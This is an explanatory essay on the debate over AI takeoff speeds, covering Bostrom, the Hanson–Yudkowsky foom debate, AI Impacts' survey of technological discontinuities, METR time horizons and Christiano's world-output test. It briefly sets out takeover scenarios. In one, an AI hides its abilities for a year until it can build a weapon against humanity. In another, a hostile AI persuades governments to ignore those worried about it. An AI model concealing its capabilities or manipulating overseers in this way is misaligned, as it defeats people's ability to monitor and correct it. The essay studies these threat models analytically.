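# How the 2018 Case for Gradual AI Progress Came to Imply Many Developers and Early Warning

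## The older picture of a sudden takeoff by one project

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The term doesn't specify when that period begins, so a takeoff could start a century from now and last only a week. People disagree about how long the change would last, how many parties would bring it about, and whether outsiders would see it coming. The research group AI Impacts noted in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) that the criteria for a takeoff are usually vague. Writers have used the same words for very different spans of time.

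Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a sudden takeoff in blog essays in 2008. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea a more systematic treatment in 2014. Later writers argued against this picture. In outline, one project builds an AI that can do AI research, and the AI improves itself. Within a short time it is so far ahead of everyone else that its builders, or the AI itself, can decide what happens next, and the rest of the world finds out late or not at all.

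### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described takeoff as a rise in machine intelligence. It starts when a machine matches the general intellectual ability of an ordinary adult who has the usual books, computers and other aids. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He classified possible takeoffs by how long they would last.

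A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments can try one policy after another, universities can train new experts, and rival states can negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which is long enough to turn existing institutions to the problem but too short to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and then everything depends on preparations that people made beforehand. "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," Bostrom wrote. (His "slow" is much slower than the "slow takeoff" of the 2018 debate, which could be over in a few years and which he would have called moderate.)

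Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one. In his account, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the "optimization power" applied to it, or the skilled design effort that goes into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He saw reasons for recalcitrance to be low around the human level. A single missing insight might have held back the whole field, a machine that had just learned to read with understanding might be able to read the Library of Congress in a few weeks, or its owners might be able to simply buy it more hardware. Optimization power would rise as success drew in money and talent. It would rise much faster past what he called the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work accounts for most of its further improvement.

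In Bostrom's worked example, *I* is the system's capability and *c* is a constant amount of outside effort. He supposes that recalcitrance falls in proportion as capability rises. Capability then grows exponentially at the rate *cI*, and his numbers imply a doubling every 18 months. If the system also contributes effort equal to its own capability, the rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*. At the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, total effort has doubled. The next doubling of capability takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and within 17.9 months of the crossover capability has grown a thousandfold. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, although Bostrom expected physical limits to slow growth before then. The system still passes through every intermediate level, though very quickly, and the whole explosion after the crossover falls inside his moderate band.

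Some sympathetic readers did not accept the argument. Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran an online reading group on the book, and in her post on this chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), she reconstructed the argument in ten steps and said she did not think it held. The step she found most controversial was that fast progress before the crossover would either turn explosive or mean that the crossover was close. She gave the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the gain to Google's own work would be about 0.05%. This feedback has little effect unless a project supplies a very large share of its own inputs. A commenter on the post also asked why the builders of a nearly human-level system would have passed up easy gains such as the unread libraries and unbought hardware.

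### Why speed favoured a single winner

Bostrom then asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, or a lead in technology and other means large enough to let it take control of the world. A project with such an advantage could form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

His answer compares how long the takeoff lasts with how far the second project trails the first. To estimate that lag, he looked at six technologies that the great powers raced to acquire in the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the fusion bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The gaps between the leader and its nearest follower were roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. All of these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. So if takeoff takes days, the first project will almost certainly finish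 before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects advance together and none has to get far ahead. A moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

Bostrom himself noted, however, that projects whose takeoffs overlap may still end up with very different capabilities. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its rival. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the crossover. Because growth speeds up, the six-month lead has become an enormous gap in capability. On Bostrom's account, a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely, but a moderate one can produce a single winner too.

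He also considered copying, which usually reduces a leader's advantage. Rivals can imitate a published idea, hire the people who had it, or steal it. But a follower who falls too far behind may be unable to use what the leader has learned, and an AI system, unlike a company, has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire. The weight of this argument depends on the project reaching a stage where the AI does most of the work, because until then it has human staff and leaks like any other project.

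### The 2008 debate

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was the sharpest early opponent of this picture. He and Yudkowsky debated it for several weeks in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky defined "foom", his word for the explosion, as a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

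Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be fast because improvements in AI would feed back into AI research. Technology has grown roughly exponentially while human brains have stayed much the same. He saw no reason for growth to keep following that curve once the technology being improved was also doing the research. Either each improvement would lead to too few further ones and the process would fizzle out, or it would run away. A smooth, gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

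His case for locality, meaning that the explosion would happen inside one system, rested on the state of AI research at the time. Projects wrote their own code on incompatible designs and shared almost nothing that their programs had learned. An AI that found a way to improve itself would therefore keep both the improvement and the further gains that built on it. He also wrote that "you can't count on warning, or time to react," and compared the situation to a nuclear reactor, where neutron output can double in a tenth of a second when each fission sets off an average of just 1.0006 further prompt fissions.

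Hanson asked where such a system would get its advantage. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can take over most industries, and he asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who realized in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought the same of minds. In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he compared a mind to New York, which he said is powerful because of everything that has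 accumulated there, and argued that a better-planned city in the desert would attract few residents.

Hanson also argued from history that each great transition had left a smaller share of the gains to whoever came first. When humans first spread, they displaced their rivals almost entirely. Farming, by his estimate, spread about half through farmers taking land and half through their neighbours copying them. The Industrial Revolution gave its birthplaces an edge, but they needed trading partners, and other regions could imitate them. Hanson attributed this trend mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected the gains from AI to be spread over many parties too. He allowed a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and was glad that somebody was working on that possibility.

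Yudkowsky answered that the better precedent was the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in brain design let one species surpass all the others. Neither man changed the other's mind much. At root, they disagreed about whether a mind's power comes mostly from a few deep design insights or from a large body of accumulated knowledge, and in 2008 neither had a system to test the question on.

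Hanson could accept extremely fast growth while denying that one project would keep the gains. In his model of economic history, growth has jumped to a much faster rate several times, and Bostrom calculated from Hanson's figures that another jump of similar size would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on a motion about how much of the new world the first movers would control.

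Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years. Hanson replied that if outsiders could see the AI after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". In this exchange, whether people get any warning depends on secrecy as well as speed.

### One package, three answers

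Participants could separate these questions when they tried, but the picture that reached most readers combined them. In Bostrom's scheme, the length of the takeoff largely determines the rest. In a slow takeoff, the news gets out and several projects advance together, while in a fast one, a single project finishes before word can spread. The standard story also left no room for a long period in which the public used weaker versions. Hanson summed it up as a brain in a box in a basement, unimportant one week and stronger than the rest of the world soon after.

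Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who would later write one of the two main statements of the gradual view, was already making these connections in 2014. Commenting on the reading group's next post, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He added that without rapid change, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later Astral Codex Ten recap for general readers, describes a slow takeoff as one with visible signs, time to test AIs slightly below human level, and many competing parties shaping the outcome, whereas a fast takeoff gives little warning and puts a single actor in control.

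Gradual progress does not by itself rule out a lone winner or guarantee early warning, though anyone who had learned the subject this way could easily conclude that it does. Even if a sudden jump would produce a single winner, it does not follow that gradual progress would produce several. Removing the sudden jump weakens the case for a lone winner by taking away the main reason to expect one, but one could still emerge in other ways, as in Bostrom's case of two projects six months apart.

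In February 2018, AI Impacts and Christiano both argued that advanced AI would probably arrive through gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. AI Impacts drew on its survey of sudden jumps in past technologies, and Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff based on the growth of world output. Over the next three years, many readers took that view to imply three further claims: many developers would be close to the frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence at the time, released or not), weaker AI would be in wide use before advanced AI arrived, and people would notice and understand the failures of weaker AI while there was still time to act on them.

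## The AI Impacts survey of sudden jumps in technology

Anyone who predicts a large sudden jump in AI has to show why AI is different, unless such jumps are common in technology. AI Impacts tried to find out how common they are by collecting and measuring historical cases, and in 2018 it based its case for gradual AI progress partly on the result.

The work took years, and people quote figures from different stages of it. Grace (2015) began it in January 2015 with the history of explosives. If a given weight of explosive could blow up one tree stump in the year 800, the same weight could blow up a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. That August, AI Impacts (2015) offered between $50 and $500 for further examples. It then knew of two good ones, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.

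By February 2018 the team had verified about five jumps, each worth more than ten years of earlier progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reported these jumps and noted that the investigation was incomplete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.) The survey most readers have in mind came two years later, when *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) presented ten large jumps from 37 technological trends. The 2018 argument therefore rested on a much smaller collection than the one people now cite for it.

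### How the method works

AI Impacts calls a sudden jump a discontinuity, meaning a single advance that puts some measure of progress well above its past trend. It measures the size of the jump by how many years of earlier progress the advance equals.

The researchers began with a suspected jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and chose a metric it should have affected, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could gin in a day. They collected historical figures for that metric, decided what the trend had been up to the suspected jump, and compared the new value with that trend. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten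 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large, and it ignores those under ten.

The same arithmetic can be applied to real data on the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Before 1858, a message could cross the ocean only as fast as a ship. In *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, AI Impacts tracked the speed of a 140-character message in knots. The fastest ships went from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of about 0.21 knots a year. The cable carried a short message at the equivalent of about 455 knots. At the ships' rate of improvement, the extra 441 knots or so would have taken about 2,085 years, the figure AI Impacts published. Subtracting the two years between the last ship record and the cable hardly changes it.

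That number depends heavily on two choices. The researchers assumed that ships had been gaining a fixed number of knots each year. If they had assumed a fixed percentage instead, about 1.7% a year on the same figures, the cable would have been roughly 200 years ahead of the trend rather than 2,000. They also chose the length of the message, "somewhat arbitrarily" by their own account. The cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words, and there may have been no progress in 1858 for messages that long. The cable failed within weeks, but for short messages the jump is large under either assumption about ship speeds.

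The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, is a different case because the technology behind it had been improving step by step. *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* reports that the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic in 1945 was a Lockheed Constellation aircraft, at 288 knots. In 1957 the R-7 could do it at about 10,000 knots, a discontinuity of about 500 years. AI Impacts was unsure of the missile's exact speed but showed that this hardly mattered. For the jump to fall below 100 years, the R-7 would have had to fly at less than 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow would fall far short of the other side.

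A ballistic missile cannot cross an ocean until it is travelling very fast. Rockets could therefore improve for years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, then beat it by a huge margin on the first successful attempt. Grace thought someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. She gave a similar explanation for the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919. Aeroplanes were already faster than ships by the time they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Steady progress in a technology can thus produce a discontinuity in a measure people care about.

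In the final step, a researcher decided whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning that it clearly broke with an established trend, or whether the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to tell. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves a good deal to judgement here. Researchers assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly had some other shape, and they generally did not search for a better fit.

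The choice of trend mattered for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Grace still kept it on the list of large, robust jumps.

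### What the 2020 survey counted

Ten events passed both tests, with a jump of at least 100 years and a clear break from the earlier trend.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
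| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
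| R-7 missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

It is an odd list. Several of the inventions changed history, but the Paris Gun was a German weapon too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city, and the *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Some famous inventions are missing. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and the researchers did not count the printing press as a robust case, partly because they had book production figures only for every 50 or 100 years.

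The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), describes the same data from April 2020, though its totals could be mistaken for those of a later and larger survey. It lists 38 trends and 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Grace gave the number of trends as 37 at the start of her update and 38 in its summary. Most of the difference in totals comes from counting discontinuities rather than events, since one event can cause a jump in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, under three definitions of the tallest structure, while the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight count twice each. The ten events therefore account for 14 of the 88 discontinuities. Another five events caused robust jumps of between ten and 100 years. The remaining 48 events broke with trends so unclear that the break meant little.

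Grace also noticed that jumps tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconduction, for example, rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 afterwards. She called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds up, people who see a jump can often expect faster progress to follow.

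### From the counts to a base rate for AI

In 2018 AI Impacts wrote of an "extremely low base rate for all technologies", meaning that someone who knew nothing specific about AI should consider a large jump very unlikely. It then reviewed the reasons AI might be an exception and found none convincing.

Five verified cases were weak support for that phrase, since the number depended on how well the team had searched. Grace later conceded that she had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few to find. The team then came across many in places where it was not particularly looking. In 2020 she wrote that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)".

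The 2020 data contain several possible base rates. About 32% of the trends had a large, robust discontinuity. The average trend had 0.001 such discontinuities a year, or one in a thousand years. These discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points but 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The yearly figure is the relevant one for whether AI will jump next year. But the 2018 debate was about whether AI would reach a particular level, roughly that of a human, by a jump or by small steps. The 14% figure is the closest match for that question, and a chance of about one in seven is hard to call extremely low.

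These percentages are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. It gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering the bounty and searching online for images of abrupt graphs. It therefore described its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. A random set of trends would presumably contain fewer jumps, which favors the gradual view.

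The choice of metrics has a less obvious effect. AI Impacts left out measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as seltzer deliveries to Grace's street after her household found a cheap shop. Among the remaining measures, the number of discontinuities depended heavily on the type of metric. The 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and none had a large discontinuity. If AI follows the same pattern, its overall usefulness should rise fairly smoothly while particular abilities improve in sudden jumps.

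AI Impacts also excluded the first entry in any series. The number of scooters in the world was zero until someone built one, so in the survey's units the first scooter represented infinitely many years of progress. The method needs at least two earlier data points to measure a jump. This exclusion matters for AI because people who expect a jump often regard AGI as the first of its kind, and the survey cannot count such cases. AI Impacts replied that an important new capability would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That may be right, but the survey did not test it.

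Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had sent AI Impacts many suggestions, tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, assuming that its editors had not been thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated the jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) as big. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives 4 in 50, and he rounded that to about 10%. A member of the AI Impacts team then compared his list with the survey's. Seven technologies that Sempere had rated as big jumps were also in the survey, and three of them had passed, which is not far from his guess of a third.

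Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but his measurements are worse. He had no data series for most of his cases, and he warned that someone with his interests might see jumps too readily. He also looked at whole technologies rather than single metrics, and the whole history of aviation has more chances to include a jump than a single record for airspeed. The 10% covers a technology's entire history, so the chance of a jump at a particular moment, such as the arrival of human-level AI, would be lower unless there were some reason to expect one then. He raised the figure to 30% for AI, but said he had not done so in a principled way.

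These estimates agree reasonably well. Large jumps are uncommon in any one year, but a sizeable minority of technologies have had one. Some readers remembered jumps as much rarer than this. One returned to the 2020 update after about two years and was surprised by how many jumps it listed. He had remembered its message as "discontinuities barely happen at all, maybe nukes, and even that's questionable". The data never supported that summary, and anyone who used it as a premise about AI assumed a lower base rate of jumps than AI Impacts had found.

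### Whether AI itself has jumped

The survey contained little about AI. In 2018 some people were already citing AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, as a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts had not investigated the claim. It said that if recent AI progress included even one substantial jump on a measure people had already been trying to improve, it would expect more of them around AGI. Sempere noted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that AI Impacts also had Go-playing programs on its list of cases to check. AI Impacts marked that case as particularly important.

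The 2020 update covered two AI trends, which Grace said was not very many, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of earlier results, though the contest had been running for just two years.

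Much better data now exist. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in about half its attempts. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary of METR's original paper of March 2025, gives time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and nearly two hours for o3 (2025). Over the whole period the horizon doubled about every seven months.

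In January 2026 METR revised its time horizon estimates after adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. Its new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the revision, estimates even faster growth from 2024 onwards, at about tenfold a year compared with 3.3-fold in the older estimate.

None of these models comes close to being a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. One of the larger steps was Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists it at about 12 hours and the next best model at the time, GPT-5.2, at about 5.9. That is one doubling, or seven months of progress at the old rate and a little over four at the new one, before subtracting the time between the two releases. Even this gap may be due more to imprecise measurement than to the model, since METR first reported 14.5 hours and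 corrected the figure in March.

But a ten-year threshold makes it very easy for AI progress to count as gradual. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes about 14.4 doublings, or 8.4 years at seven months each. A single model that covered that whole distance overnight would still have fallen short of a moderate discontinuity. A reader of Grace's update had raised this objection in general terms, arguing that measuring jumps in years practically excludes any field that is already moving fast. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, another reader calculated that a secret trillion-dollar AI project, at a time when the largest known ones cost about $100 million, would register as a jump of slightly under four years.

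The size of the individual steps is better evidence for continuity. Each record-setting model has tended to beat the last by a factor of about two, often less, and no model has had a horizon a hundred times longer than its predecessor's. On this measure, AI progress was continuous from 2019 to early 2026.

After that the measurements become less informative. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. According to Metavert, an early version of Claude Mythos reportedly reached at least 16 hours in 2026, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A jump well beyond that limit would not show up as one in the data.

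The drop in doubling time from seven months to about four is an acceleration, which AI Impacts distinguishes from a discontinuity. A discontinuity is a single point far above the trend set by earlier points. In an acceleration, each new point rises only a little more than it would have on the old trend, and the gap builds up over many points. Suppose two series start from the same level, one doubling every seven months and the other every 4.3. After two years, the first has grown 11-fold and the second 48-fold. The slower series would need about 15 more months to reach that level, although no single step in the faster series was unusual. AI Impacts' researchers generally began a new trend from the third point of a faster period, so they would soon have stopped comparing new models with the old trend.

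The survey's land speed records are an example of this. They had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, and then rose by 164 miles per hour a year. No car was ten years ahead of a straight-line trend through all the records.

A steeper curve can surprise people, just as a jump can. In early 2026 a METR researcher explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have put the best time horizon at a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month after making forecasts for 2026, the researcher already found the ones for software engineering much too conservative. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates the problem with two graphs, one of a true step and one of a smooth curve so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. A commenter on Sempere's estimate wrote that the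 growth of large ships may look continuous to a researcher with the shipyards' records, but asked whether it had looked that way from Tokugawa Japan.

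## Slow takeoff defined by the growth of world output

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, tried to gauge how quickly the world would change, which measures of AI capability don't settle. He used the growth of world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. He thought this growth was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

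To double in *n* years, output has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*n*) each year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, it doubles in about 23 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. An eight-year doubling requires about 9% a year, and a two-year doubling about 41%. Slow takeoff therefore means that the world spends several years growing at about six times the present rate before growth exceeds thirty times the present rate. Christiano expected this because a somewhat weaker AI would come first and would already be enough for growth of, say, 50% a year. He guessed that the gap between that stage and 100% growth would last years rather than months or decades.

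### Three invented paths

The table gives yearly growth in world output for three imaginary worlds. Suppose that AI capability rises smoothly in the third.

| Year | Rising growth | Sudden jump | Trend, then catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| 6 | 45% | 3% | 3% |
| 7 | 70% | 3% | 3% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | Civilization ends |

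The world with rising growth has a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. Its output grows about 2.5-fold over years 3 to 6, and the first one-year doubling doesn't begin until year 8. Even so, it takes only seven years to go from ordinary growth to a doubling every year.

The world with the sudden jump fails the test because its output grows by less than 13% over any four years before year 8. It also shows why the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Output more than doubles over years 5 to 8 because it doubles in year 8, so if the intervals could overlap, almost any one-year doubling would pass. Requiring only that the four-year doubling finish first wouldn't prevent this, because about ten and a half months into year 8, six weeks before the one-year doubling ends, output is already twice what it was four years earlier.

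Yudkowsky expected something like the third of these worlds. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his commentary on Christiano's essay and of a conversation between the two, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that better technology wouldn't raise output before then because technology isn't what limits it. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay is bureaucracy. Countries could become much richer by opening their borders and building houses, but the law stops them, and it would stop AIs from building houses too. He thought output could double over four years first only if somebody had an AI broad enough to transform the economy but too limited to lead to anything catastrophic, and if regulators allowed its use at least four years before the catastrophe.

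An AI might also hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. The AI believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of destroying humanity, so its best plan is to hide its abilities for a year. During that year, world output grows more slowly than its abilities would allow.

In the third world, output never doubles in a single year, unless one follows Yudkowsky's half-serious suggestion and counts an AI consuming the solar system. Christiano's prediction fails either way because no four-year doubling happens, even though capability never jumps. The output test and the survey of technological jumps therefore measure different things, so evidence that AI improves in small steps doesn't by itself show that the world will pass Christiano's test.

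### Larger effects, sooner

Christiano thought the two sides mostly agreed about the world after superintelligence but disagreed about the world just before it. He wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, and sooner. If superintelligence arrives in year 8 in every column of the table, the world with rising growth is already unrecognizable in year 6, while the other two look normal.

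Yudkowsky called this way of putting it "disingenuous". It dates large effects relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who disagree about how AI works also disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose one person expects ordinary growth until a superintelligence appears in 2030, and another expects growth to pass 19% in 2036 and superintelligence to follow in 2040. The second person expects large effects four years before superintelligence, but six years later than the first person does. Christiano's statement is true when time is measured back from superintelligence, but it gives no reason to expect large effects by any particular date.

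Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's account of the fast view, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expected that growth would never reach 3,000%, because by then nobody would be left to produce anything.

### Precedents in the record of world output

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was responsible for the search, took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, which drew mostly on a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

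He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It probably also broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, when it doubled in 6,000 years although no earlier doubling on record had taken as few as 24,000. The data for that period are thin. Output had grown by about $0.6 billion in the 15,000 years before 10,000 BC, and at that pace the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

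One period was nearly an exception. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years just before, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output then shrank for a while, so part of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by the same four-to-one rule. Christiano had said that he set his threshold to be faster than any plausible precedent, but he accepted that this was wrong when someone pointed him to Kokotajlo's result. He was still sceptical of the numbers and expected later revisions to make the ancient accelerations less sharp. His scepticism was reasonable, since the early figures seem to combine rough population estimates with an assumption that output per person hardly changed. Still, the best available record contains one or two fast takeoffs of this kind, so nobody can rule out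 another by saying that it has never happened.

### Christiano's own odds

Christiano never treated a slow takeoff as certain. In 2021 he estimated about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff by his own test, and a 10–20% chance of the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Christiano later raised the first number. A post called *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objected that AI could improve steadily and still have little effect on total output until it was close to transforming everything. Christiano replied with an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, taking the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human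 output, so the total was about one unit. With ordinary growth in human output included, the total therefore doubled over those four years, so the example passes the test.

The result changes if AI output grows fivefold each year. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI output is about a third of human output, and total output has grown by only about half over the previous four years. This scenario fails the test even though AI output grew at a steady rate. The dividing line is AI output growth of a little above threefold a year, and Christiano thought the output of general AI systems was already growing faster than threefold when he replied.

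Christiano expected several things to slow takeoff. AI and human workers would probably produce more together than separately, which would raise output earlier, and computers and large experiments would remain scarce even when AI labour was plentiful. But AI systems might do far more AI research than people ever had, which would speed up progress while AI output was still small relative to the whole economy. He also noted that whether takeoff counted as slow could depend on how one prices AI research relative to other intellectual work.

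Overall, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability came from scenarios close to the line between slow and fast, and his probability for a very abrupt jump had fallen below 10%. The leading advocate of gradual progress had therefore become more confident that progress would be gradual, but less confident that it would meet his own test for a slow takeoff. Citing the slow-takeoff view as a single prediction is ambiguous because it could refer to either claim.

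### Losing control before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo thought output was the wrong thing to watch. He cared about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. He saw no good reason to assume that they would happen at the same time.

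His examples are mostly about cost and time. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but a political faction could find a secret AI adviser worth a million dollars a day. New products need testing, factories and customers, while a coup may need none of these. A hostile AI might not even have to seize power at first. If it could persuade governments to keep ignoring the few people worried about it, its position would improve over time. Rival powers might also keep their best AI to themselves, in which case it would add little to measured output.

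Kokotajlo also offered a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output didn't grow much faster until the nineteenth century. Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

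Christiano also replied that companies would develop AI products much faster than past products, so they could deploy one generation and raise growth before a much better one arrived. Neither man persuaded the other. Kokotajlo's argument shows that normal growth figures are poor evidence of safety, though, as he acknowledged, it doesn't show that control will be lost before growth rises.

### Bottlenecks in the rest of the economy

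Economists have a separate reason to expect output to lag behind AI. Suppose an economy spends half its money on things AI can produce and half on things it can't, and people always want the two in fixed proportions. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the same spending buys about 82% more of everything. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, total output still doesn't quite double, so even a huge further improvement in AI adds little to output.

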